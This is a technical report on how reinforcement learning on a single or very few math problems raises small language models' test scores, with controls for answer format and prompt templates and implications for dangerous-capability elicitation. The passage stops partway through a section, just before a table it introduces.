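# What reinforcement learning on very few examples reveals about language models' latent capabilities, and what it means for dangerous-capability evaluations

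## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and the meaning of latent capability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely. Developers usually use thousands of problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one problem, and a small model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. One interpretation is that the model already had most of the ability and ordinary testing had missed it. This possibility matters outside mathematics because developers also test whether models could help with something dangerous, such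 as a cyberattack, and some of those tests involve no further training.

### Base models and two ways of training them further

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result, before any training to follow instructions or to reason, is called a base model. Given a mathematics problem, a base model may solve it or may continue the text in some other way, since many continuations are plausible. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models given no examples in the prompt often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but that the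 same models also produced well-formatted solutions to hard problems when sampled enough times.

Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. This is the same operation used in pretraining, applied to chosen data. The model receives the whole text of a correct answer, including any steps it would not have written itself.

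RLVR supplies much less. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a human judge might. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a check that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, which were mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that a program can test. For programming tasks, the check can be a set of test cases. The checker needs the correct final answer, but the model isn't shown that answer, and nobody needs to write out the working.

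In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without any SFT. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 sampled answers to each of 32 questions. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required form. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

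*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each training answer has a coefficient, and the update raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to it. In SFT, the answers come from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the current model and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative. SFT can therefore raise the probability of a solution that the model would never have produced, as long as someone has written it down, whereas RLVR can act only on answers that the model samples.

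### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek and Wang et al. both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao et al. introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. (The "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how well an answer will do, and rewards answers that beat the estimate. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

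A step begins with a group of G complete answers, or rollouts, to one problem. The checker gives each rollout a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two successes add up to +3.46 and the six failures to −3.46, so the advantages sum to zero. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives about +1.62 and −0.54.

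The update raises the probability of the two correct rollouts and lowers that of the six wrong ones, each in proportion to its advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces mistaken lines in solutions that reach the right answer and makes sound lines in failed solutions less likely. Training can favor the steps that tend to lead to right answers only over many rollouts. Two mechanisms usually keep the changes small. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

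Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how strong the resulting push is. With right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving the two brakes aside, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a direction that points from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones. For groups of eight, their formulas give these values:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier on the update |
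|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

The first and last rows matter most here. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward has no effect on the model. The same happens if all eight are right. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such unanimous groups are common. A model that solves a problem half the time will produce a unanimous group of eight less than 1% of the time, but a model that solves it 5% of the time will produce one about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is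 to keep sampling and discard unanimous groups until the batch contains only mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates, but it cannot produce a signal from a problem that the model never solves.

A problem contributes nothing to training while the model fails every attempt at it. In ordinary RLVR, practice on other problems may eventually enable the model to solve it. One-example training has no other problems, so the reward can start to improve the model only if the model already sometimes gets the answer right.

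This scheme gives rare successes a large weight. One correct rollout among eight has an advantage of +2.65, against +1.00 in an evenly split group. Some researchers regard the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems as a bias, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook treatment, notes that this change gives less weight to problems with many failures and a few successes, although they may hold a valuable signal. One would also expect an ability that the model has but seldom uses to appear on these problems.

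### Latent capability, elicitation and teaching

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small intervention. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, through better prompts, access to tools or training. Teaching is training that gives the model an ability it lacked.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one may look identical in zero-shot tests, in which the prompt contains no worked examples. Improvement after training doesn't distinguish them either, since accuracy can rise in both cases. The difference matters because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas an absent one requires information that the model lacks, which the paper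 describes as a higher and more predictable barrier.

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning does not determine whether training creates a capability or elicits an existing one. SFT on solutions from a stronger model may give a model something new, while SFT on answers in a tidier format may only make its existing behaviour more consistent. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give.

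How large an effect redistribution can have follows from the mathematics. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the KL penalty. The best possible outcome of the training is then a model that gives y with probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which is enough to raise a model's pass@1 on a problem from 0.1% to about 96%, though the base model could already produce every correct answer the trained model gives. The formula describes an ideal optimum, but actual training has to find correct answers by sampling. If the base model would need a billion attempts to produce one, it will in practice never be rewarded.

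This last case also shows a problem with the phrase "already has". A language model gives some probability to practically any string of tokens, so in a strict sense it can produce every answer, and no training would count as teaching. Li and Liu therefore consider only what a model can produce in practice under finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation, which they call its accessible support. Training that makes behaviour within this set more reliable is elicitation, while training that enlarges the set is what they term capability creation, which corresponds to teaching. They offer the concept as a diagnostic aid and do not claim that there is only one way to measure it. The set depends on the budget, since a solution that appears once in 100,000 samples can realistically be found with a million samples but not with ten.

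The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured test score and the score it reaches after a stated amount of further elicitation. It too depends on the method and budget, so a model has many elicitation gaps. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a base model with seven billion parameters averaged 6.4% across test questions from mathematics, the sciences and other subjects. One example problem in the prompt raised the average to as much as 19.4%, and reinforcement learning on a selected set of more than a thousand problems raised it to 25.0%. The gap is therefore 13.0 points relative to the best single-example prompt and 18.6 points relative to that training run, and a third method could yield another figure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it states the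 elicitation used.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities should match the effort of someone who might misuse the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines capability elicitation as estimating the score a model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would apply. The evaluator compares that score with a capability threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question.

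Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a single problem, with a yes-or-no check on the model's answers, sharply raised its scores on hundreds of different test problems. One problem can hardly contain the mathematics needed for all of them. Pretraining is the obvious candidate for where the ability came from, but some of the gain might reflect tidier answers or test problems that the model had met before, and some of it might be new ability. If much of the ability was there all along and ordinary tests missed it, evaluators may also miss other capabilities when they test a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

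## Training on a single problem: the experiments and their results

By early 2025, evidence suggested that RLVR could work with far fewer problems than developers were using. A selection method called LIMR ranked the problems in MATH, a standard training set, by how closely a model's progress on each one tracked its average progress on the whole set. Li and colleagues report that training on the 1,389 problems it selected gave better results than training on all of the roughly 8,000. Wang and colleagues then trained on a single problem to find out how far the number could be reduced.

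### The problem and the training run

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. They drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems with answers, many of them from competitions. They first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps and recorded how often it solved each problem on each pass through the set. They then ranked the problems by the variance of these success rates, which is zero for a problem the model always or never solves and high for one it fails at first and solves later.

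In the top-ranked problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The model has to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first case gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256. The second gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.70. The answer recorded in the dataset is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

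The untrained model already almost solves this problem. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 57.8% of the time and 12.8, the answer that earns the reward, 6.3% of the time. It usually reduced the problem to finding the cube root of 2,048, and its attempts varied only in how they calculated it. At that success rate, about 40% of groups of eight attempts would include a rewarded answer, so GRPO had a training signal from the first step.

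Training on a second problem, ranked thirteenth, gave slightly better results. The problem gives three points on a circle and asks for the value of m at which the line mx + y − 1 = 0 cuts off a chord of length 4. The recorded answer, 4/3, is correct, and the untrained model found it in 21.9% of attempts.

To fill a training batch, Wang and colleagues copied the chosen problem 128 times. The model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per step. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on format. The training objective included the usual KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which makes answers more varied by favouring a wider spread of probability over the possible next tokens. The runs lasted up to 2,000 steps on eight A100 graphics processors.

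### One problem against 1,209

The circle problem alone produced the rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems, including this one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. The sail and circle problems together did slightly better, at 74.8% and 36.6%, which is about level with the 36.7% average from a training set of 7,500 problems. The sail problem on its own came close to the full set on every test:

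| Test | Untrained (%) | Sail problem only (%) | All 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| Average | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |

Two details slightly inflate the trained models' measured gains. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same six tests, an advantage the untrained model didn't have. The untrained model also scored 39.6% on MATH500, instead of 36.0%, when the training software saved it at a different numerical precision. Neither detail comes close to explaining a gain of more than 37 points, but they make differences of a point or two between the last two columns weak evidence, especially on AIME, where each test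 has only 30 problems.

The model also improved on topics other than that of the training problem. After training on the circle problem, its score on the algebra questions in MATH500 rose from 37.1% to 89.5%, and on the number theory questions from 24.2% to 83.9%. Its score on the geometry questions rose less, from 39.0% to 63.4%. Training on the circle problem also raised the model's score on the easier part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

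### Progress after the model has mastered the problem

When the model trained on only the sail problem or only the circle problem, its accuracy on that problem levelled off near 100% before step 100. Test scores continued to rise, which is surprising because a group of answers that are all correct gives no training signal. In the sail run, the six-test average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In the circle run, it gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of that run's total improvement. Wang and colleagues called this post-saturation generalisation. They did not see it with the 1,209 problems, where training accuracy was still below its ceiling after 2,000 steps and test scores improved little after step 1,000.

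The late phase matters more for some problems than for others. In the sail run, most of the improvement came early. The MATH500 score was 53.8% at step 20, 69.8% at step 60 and 74.0% at step 1,860. The model overfitted only after about 1,400 steps, by which time it had attempted the problem more than 1.4 million times. At step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem were long stretches of gibberish in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems were still readable and mostly right.

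According to Wang and colleagues, the model continues to learn because the entropy bonus keeps its answers varied, so it still makes an occasional mistake. If its accuracy is 99.5%, about 4% of groups of eight answers will contain an error, or roughly five of the 128 groups in each step. A lone wrong answer in a group has a large negative advantage, so these few errors produce strong corrections. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the reward-driven part of the training signal did not vanish after step 100.

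This explains why the model keeps changing, but not why the changes help on other problems. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy bonus pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, while the mastered problem acts as a check, because the reward penalises any new habit that spoils a solution the model already knows. Some evidence fits this conjecture. Without the entropy bonus, the sail run improved little after step 150. Restoring it added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling with more randomness added another 0.8. But these experiments show only that variety helps, and Wang and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

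The late rise resembles grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new data. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters towards zero. To test for grokking, Wang and colleagues built up the training objective one term at a time. With only the reward-driven term, training on the sail problem raised the MATH500 score to 71.8%. Adding weight decay gave 71.4%, then adding the KL penalty gave 70.8%, and the full objective, which also includes the entropy bonus, gave 74.8%. Weight decay and the KL penalty without the reward-driven term left the score at 39.0%, about the untrained model's score in the same software. Weight decay therefore made no noticeable contribution, which distinguishes the effect from grokking. The terms' effects aren't additive, however,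 since the entropy bonus alone, with no reward, raised the score to 63.4%.

### Which problems work

Wang and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 14 problems. Twelve of them raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The model almost never produced the recorded answer to the remaining two. One, about folding a sheet of paper, had the wrong recorded answer (4/5 instead of 2/3) and raised the score by 18 points. The other, a two-part probability question, was too difficult for the model and raised the score by 9. Since the model was almost never rewarded on these two problems, their gains suggest that the reward may not explain the whole effect.

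The variance ranking was a poor predictor of how well training on a problem would work. Training on the problem ranked last of the 1,209 brought the model's MATH500 score to 72.2%, while training on the one ranked seventh brought it to only 64.0%. Subject matter was no better a predictor. The model did worse on number theory after training on a number theory problem than after training on a precalculus problem.

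The structure of the problem may matter more. The model's main difficulty with the sail problem was calculating the cube root of 2,048, so Wang and colleagues tried training on that calculation alone. The average score on the six tests reached 30.0%, compared with 35.0% after training on the whole problem. They suggest that the full problem allows more varied reasoning because the model also has to set up the formula and find k.

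The researchers also changed the recorded answer to the sail problem. The model reached 73.4% on MATH500 with the correct value, 12.7, about the same as with the original 12.8. It reached only 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer that the untrained model occasionally gives. A large number that the model never guessed led to a score of 64.4%, close to the result for the entropy bonus alone. So a wrong answer gave worse results when the model could find it, presumably because the reward then reinforced bad reasoning.

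### Other models

The sail problem produced gains on every model that Wang and colleagues tried, though the size of the gain varied a great deal. The table gives averages over the same six tests:

| Model | Untrained (%) | Sail problem only (%) | All 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
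| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

Training on one problem produced 95% and 87% of the gain from training on the full set for the two Qwen mathematics base models, and 65% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training on sixteen problems brought the general-purpose model's score to 21.0%, close to its full-set result.

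Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions, gained only 1.5 points. Training on the full set raised the gain to just 2.3 points, which suggests that the weak result had more to do with how this model responds to reinforcement learning than with the number of problems. Training was also unstable, and performance began to fall before step 200 in nearly every run.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model. Its average score rose with the number of training problems, from 44.3% with one to 46.8% with four, 47.9% with sixteen and 49.1% with all 1,209. With one problem, the model began to deteriorate after about 100 steps. Its earlier training may have already brought out what a single problem can, so that further progress needed more varied practice. Wang and colleagues suggest only that such a model may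 need more examples to keep training stable.

The evidence comes from small models and mathematics. The experiments included no models as large as 32 billion parameters and no programming tasks, and the effects were largest in a single model family.

An independent study tested how far the result extends. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on one or two problems, some chosen by the variance method and some at random. They used mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and logic puzzles for the logic tests. The table shows three of their eleven tests:

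| Test and model | Untrained (%) | One or two problems, three runs (%) | Full training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 40.8 | 58.7 to 65.2 | 71.0 |
| MATH500, Llama | 32.5 | 30.3 to 33.1 | 38.6 |
| SynLogic puzzles, Qwen | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 42.6 |
| SynLogic puzzles, Llama | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| KOR-Bench Operation, Qwen | 27.2 | 60.4 to 69.2 | 82.4 |
| KOR-Bench Operation, Llama | 60.4 | 69.2 to 73.6 | 76.0 |

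The SynLogic rows show the method's clearest failure. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42.6% of the test after training on thousands of puzzles, but training on one or two produced almost no improvement. By contrast, both models improved on Operation, a test of applying newly defined mathematical operations. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to "model-task alignment", meaning that one-example training works where the untrained model already has a high pass@k. The untrained models' single-attempt scores on MATH500 were only about eight points apart, so they would not have predicted the outcome. The proposed rule fits the results, but it rests on two models and a limited set of tests.

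Training failed on logic partly because the models never solved the puzzle picked by the variance method in their initial attempts, so at first there were no correct answers to reinforce. Wu and colleagues then tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen2.5-7B had initially solved five times and once, respectively, in 16 attempts each. The model quickly mastered each puzzle and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types, whereas in the mathematics experiments training on a circle problem had helped with algebra. Wu and colleagues also found that choosing a problem by variance did not consistently work better than choosing one at random.

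### From one problem to physics, chemistry and biology

Li and colleagues looked for a single training problem that would improve a model's performance across many subjects. They had strong models write problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and chose one that required an especially wide range of mathematical skills. It describes a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs, held together by 30 hydrogen bonds, and asks how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all the bonds. The recorded answer is 2, but with the constants given in the problem, the energy required is that of 2.005 photons, so 3 are needed. As with the sail problem, training produced large gains even though the recorded answer was slightly wrong.

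Training Qwen2.5-7B on this problem for 140 steps raised its average score across subjects from 6.4% to 30.8%, compared with 19.5% after training on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The single-problem training raised scores from 4.4% to 20.6% in physics, from 4.4% to 15.7% in chemistry, and from 5.1% to 54.2% in biology.

There are reasons to doubt the biology figure. Most of the biology questions were multiple choice, and random guessing would have scored above the untrained model's 5.1%, so that model was probably failing to give a usable answer, whatever it knew about biology. The comparison also measured the untrained model over 64 random samples but the trained one on a single most-likely answer. On the full version of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test that supplied many of the questions, the untrained model scored 30.3%, and training on the DNA problem raised this to 37.6%. That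 is far from a fivefold increase, but it is still better than the 31.7% reached by training on the 8,000 MATH problems. Training on the sail problem gave no improvement (29.7%), so not every problem produces broad transfer.

Li and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the mathematics and the science in the DNA problem. Training on a version with the same mathematics but no scientific setting gave an average score of 29.4%, close to the original's 30.8%. Training on a version that kept the science but supplied the intermediate results gave 26.6%. Much of the improvement in the sciences therefore occurred even without scientific content in the training problem, which fits the view that the model already had the relevant knowledge.

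The effect also appeared in somewhat larger and newer Qwen models. Training on the DNA problem raised the average score over eight tests from 28.0% to 34.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 25.1% to 34.9% for Qwen3-8B. Both models improved more than they did when trained on the MATH problems. The exception was OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with additional pretraining on long reasoning texts. The DNA problem raised its MATH500 score only from 8.6% to 14.0%, while the large set of MATH problems raised it to 73.0%. The DNA problem did improve its scores on the multiple-choice science tests.

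### Few problems, many attempts

One-example training saves data but not necessarily computation. The problem itself contains little information, but in the circle run the model made 1,024 attempts at it per step and received a new reward for each. By the time the run reached its best average, it had generated about two million answers. Training on 1,209 problems uses the same number of attempts per step. Finding the top-ranked problem had also required a 500-step run on the whole set, which added another half a million attempts. Wang and colleagues say their method does not reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning and may increase it.

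*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods using the same total number of attempts. Its own method, DoPR, draws on a pool of 16 problems rather than one, despite the "one-shot" in its name. At each step the model makes one attempt at every problem in a batch. The algorithm then picks the problem whose past rewards have varied most, with a bonus for problems that it has seldom chosen and on which the model is uncertain. Only that problem receives a full group of attempts. With a batch of 128 and groups of eight, a step would take 135 attempts instead of 1,024.

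The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average scores on six mathematics tests. Its average before training was 15.0%. The tests differ slightly from those Wang and colleagues used, so the averages are not comparable with theirs.

| Total attempts | Ordinary GRPO (%) | One problem (%) | DoPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27.8 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| 10,000 | 35.2 | 40.7 | 46.1 |
| 30,000 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 49.1 |
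| 250,000 | 49.6 | 43.6 | 49.4 |

After five thousand attempts, training on one problem scores almost ten points higher than training on the full set. That is only about five of Wang and colleagues' steps, so the first part of the improvement takes little computation as well as little data. The one-problem run then levels off, and ordinary GRPO overtakes it. This comparison somewhat disadvantages one-example training, because Zhang and colleagues left out the entropy bonus, which had mattered most late in the sail run.

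They also offer a theorem that the number of updates needed to shrink the gap to the best possible model grows only with the logarithm of the desired improvement. The proof assumes that each update points, on average, in the right direction for the whole range of problems. Repeated training on one fixed problem doesn't guarantee this, and the theorem limits the number of updates, not the number of distinct problems. The experiments are better evidence of how many problems a model needs. With ordinary GRPO, training on 16 problems gave an average of 48.4%, close to the 49.6% from all 1,209, but training on eight gave 44.0%.

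## How much of the gain is answer format and prompting

If the initial MATH500 score of 36.0% understated what the model could do before this training, part of the rise to 73.6% only corrects that error. Training on almost any problem might have produced that part of the gain.

### Failing a problem the model can solve

In these tests, the model is prompted to put its final answer inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, and a program extracts that answer and compares it with the recorded one. A model that can solve the problem may still score zero if it doesn't format its answer this way.

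One cause of the apparent gain is that the scoring program misses correct answers when the base model doesn't write them in the expected format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC school science test. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B correctly ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model gave the same answer in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers marks only the second response correct. Over 500 questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with such a program, but 9.8 points when the same responses were scored by a program that also reads plain-text answers.

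The model may also never reach an answer. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH500 ended in repetition, compared with about 20% for the 7B version and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one case the untrained model copied the equation it had to solve, then wrote "Highlight" over and over and gave no answer.

The third cause is the template, the fixed text that testers put around each question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the two Qwen mathematics base models on MATH500 with several prompts:

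| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The DeepSeek-R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons between tags, and the Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. Both models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question without a template the most familiar prompt. But the Llama and DeepSeek base models they tested answered questions more often when given a suitable template.

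Wang and colleagues tested their Qwen models with a Qwen template, so their 36.0% corresponds to the 33.0% in the table. Removing the template raises the smaller model's score to 61.8% without any training. That is about 70% of the way from 36.0% to the 72.8% it reached after training on the sail problem, although the two groups' test settings may differ in other ways. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, saw the same effect in ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and concluded that the apparent gains on MATH500 largely reflected adaptation to the template.

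### A reward for format alone

Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of format by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with a format reward. A response earned 1 if the program could find a final answer in it, correct or not. They compared the result with that of their usual outcome reward. The last column below divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from the outcome reward.

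| Test | Untrained (%) | Format reward (%) | Outcome reward (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 80% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 24% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.1 | none |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 67% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 65% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 83% |
| Average | 17.6 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 67% |

The format reward alone produces four fifths of the gain on MATH500 (29.4 of 36.8 points) and two thirds of the gain on the six-test average (11.6 of 17.4). The untrained model scores slightly higher at the training software's numerical precision, but using those scores as the baseline lowers the shares only to 78% and 62%.

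Fixing the answer format also accounts for much of the gain from ordinary RLVR on this model. When training uses all 1,209 problems, the format reward yields 77% of the MATH500 gain and 61% of the average gain. In both cases, format matters least on AIME, the hardest competition in the set. The 24% for AIME 2024 is imprecise because the test is so small, but the figure for the full training set is even lower, at 15%.

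The control also helps explain why some training problems worked better than others. Training only on a problem that asks for the cube root of 2,048, with the outcome reward, gave 65.4% on MATH500, the same as the format reward. Several of the weaker training problems gave 64% to 66%. Almost any problem the model can solve seems to fix the answer format, and a good one seems to add several more points.

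However, "format" is a slightly misleading name for what the model learned. Wang and colleagues had a second model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. It judged that 35.8% of the untrained model's responses did, while the marking program had marked 36.0% correct. So the untrained model left few correct answers outside the box, and on most of the problems it got right only after training, it had not previously reached the correct answer.

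The share of responses with a boxed answer supports the same conclusion. It rose from 59.6% before training to 97.4% at step 60 and was 94.2% at step 1,860. Dividing the MATH500 score by this share gives a rough accuracy for boxed responses of 60% before training, 72% at step 60 and 79% at step 1,860. This assumes that responses without a box earn nothing, which may not be quite true. If only the share of boxed responses had changed, the final score would have been about 57%, not 74.0%. For the model trained on the format reward, accuracy on boxed responses was about 68% by the same method, so even that reward did more than add boxes. The most likely explanation is that a model rewarded for finishing also goes off track less often before it answers, but the control does not test this.

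How much of a gain counts as format depends on which errors are classed as format errors. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that format errors on MATH500 were rare for every model it examined, and that the gains from reinforcement learning came from fewer reasoning errors. But it counts endless repetition as a reasoning error, so by its definition much of what Wang and colleagues call format fixing would count as better reasoning.

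On other tests, the model's text does contain the correct answer, but the marking program misses it. Lyu compared four pairs of 7B models, before and after ordinary RLVR, on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with marking programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with a program that treated boxed and plain answers alike, so 82% of the measured gain came from format. The figure was only about 2% for a pair of 32B models, whose base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. Lyu did not re-mark the one-problem models, but their gains on ARC and multiple-choice biology are the kind most prone to this error.

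Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Under strict scoring, which accepted only an answer after four hash signs, the score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Under lenient scoring, which used the last number in the response if there was no such answer, the gain shrank from 64.3 points to 4.6. Rewording the prompt, without training, raised the strict score to 54.4%.

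Chang and colleagues also found that training can make a model worse at following a different format. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answers in a box, then asked it to mark them with hash signs instead. In four of five runs, the share of responses in the requested format fell from about 95% by 35 to 74 percentage points. An evaluator who changes the answer format between training and testing could therefore underrate the trained model.

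### Gains without correct answers or without training

In the first of two further controls, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the entropy bonus alone and no reward. Its MATH500 score rose to 63.4% after only 20 steps, a gain 74% as large as the one from training on one problem, but its six-test average rose to 25.0%, a gain only 43% as large. With more steps the score quickly fell to zero as the output became random. The researchers suspect that the brief improvement is also format repair, because it resembles the effect of the format reward, but they have not shown this.

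Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten steps with the entropy bonus alone raised its average to 19.5%, slightly above the result from training on the sail problem and just below the result from the full set. For this model, the experiments give little reason to think that the correct answers mattered.

The second control left the model's parameters alone. The researchers put the sail problem in the prompt, together with a solution that the model itself had written, and then asked the test question. They compared this with the worked examples that Qwen's developers supply for testing:

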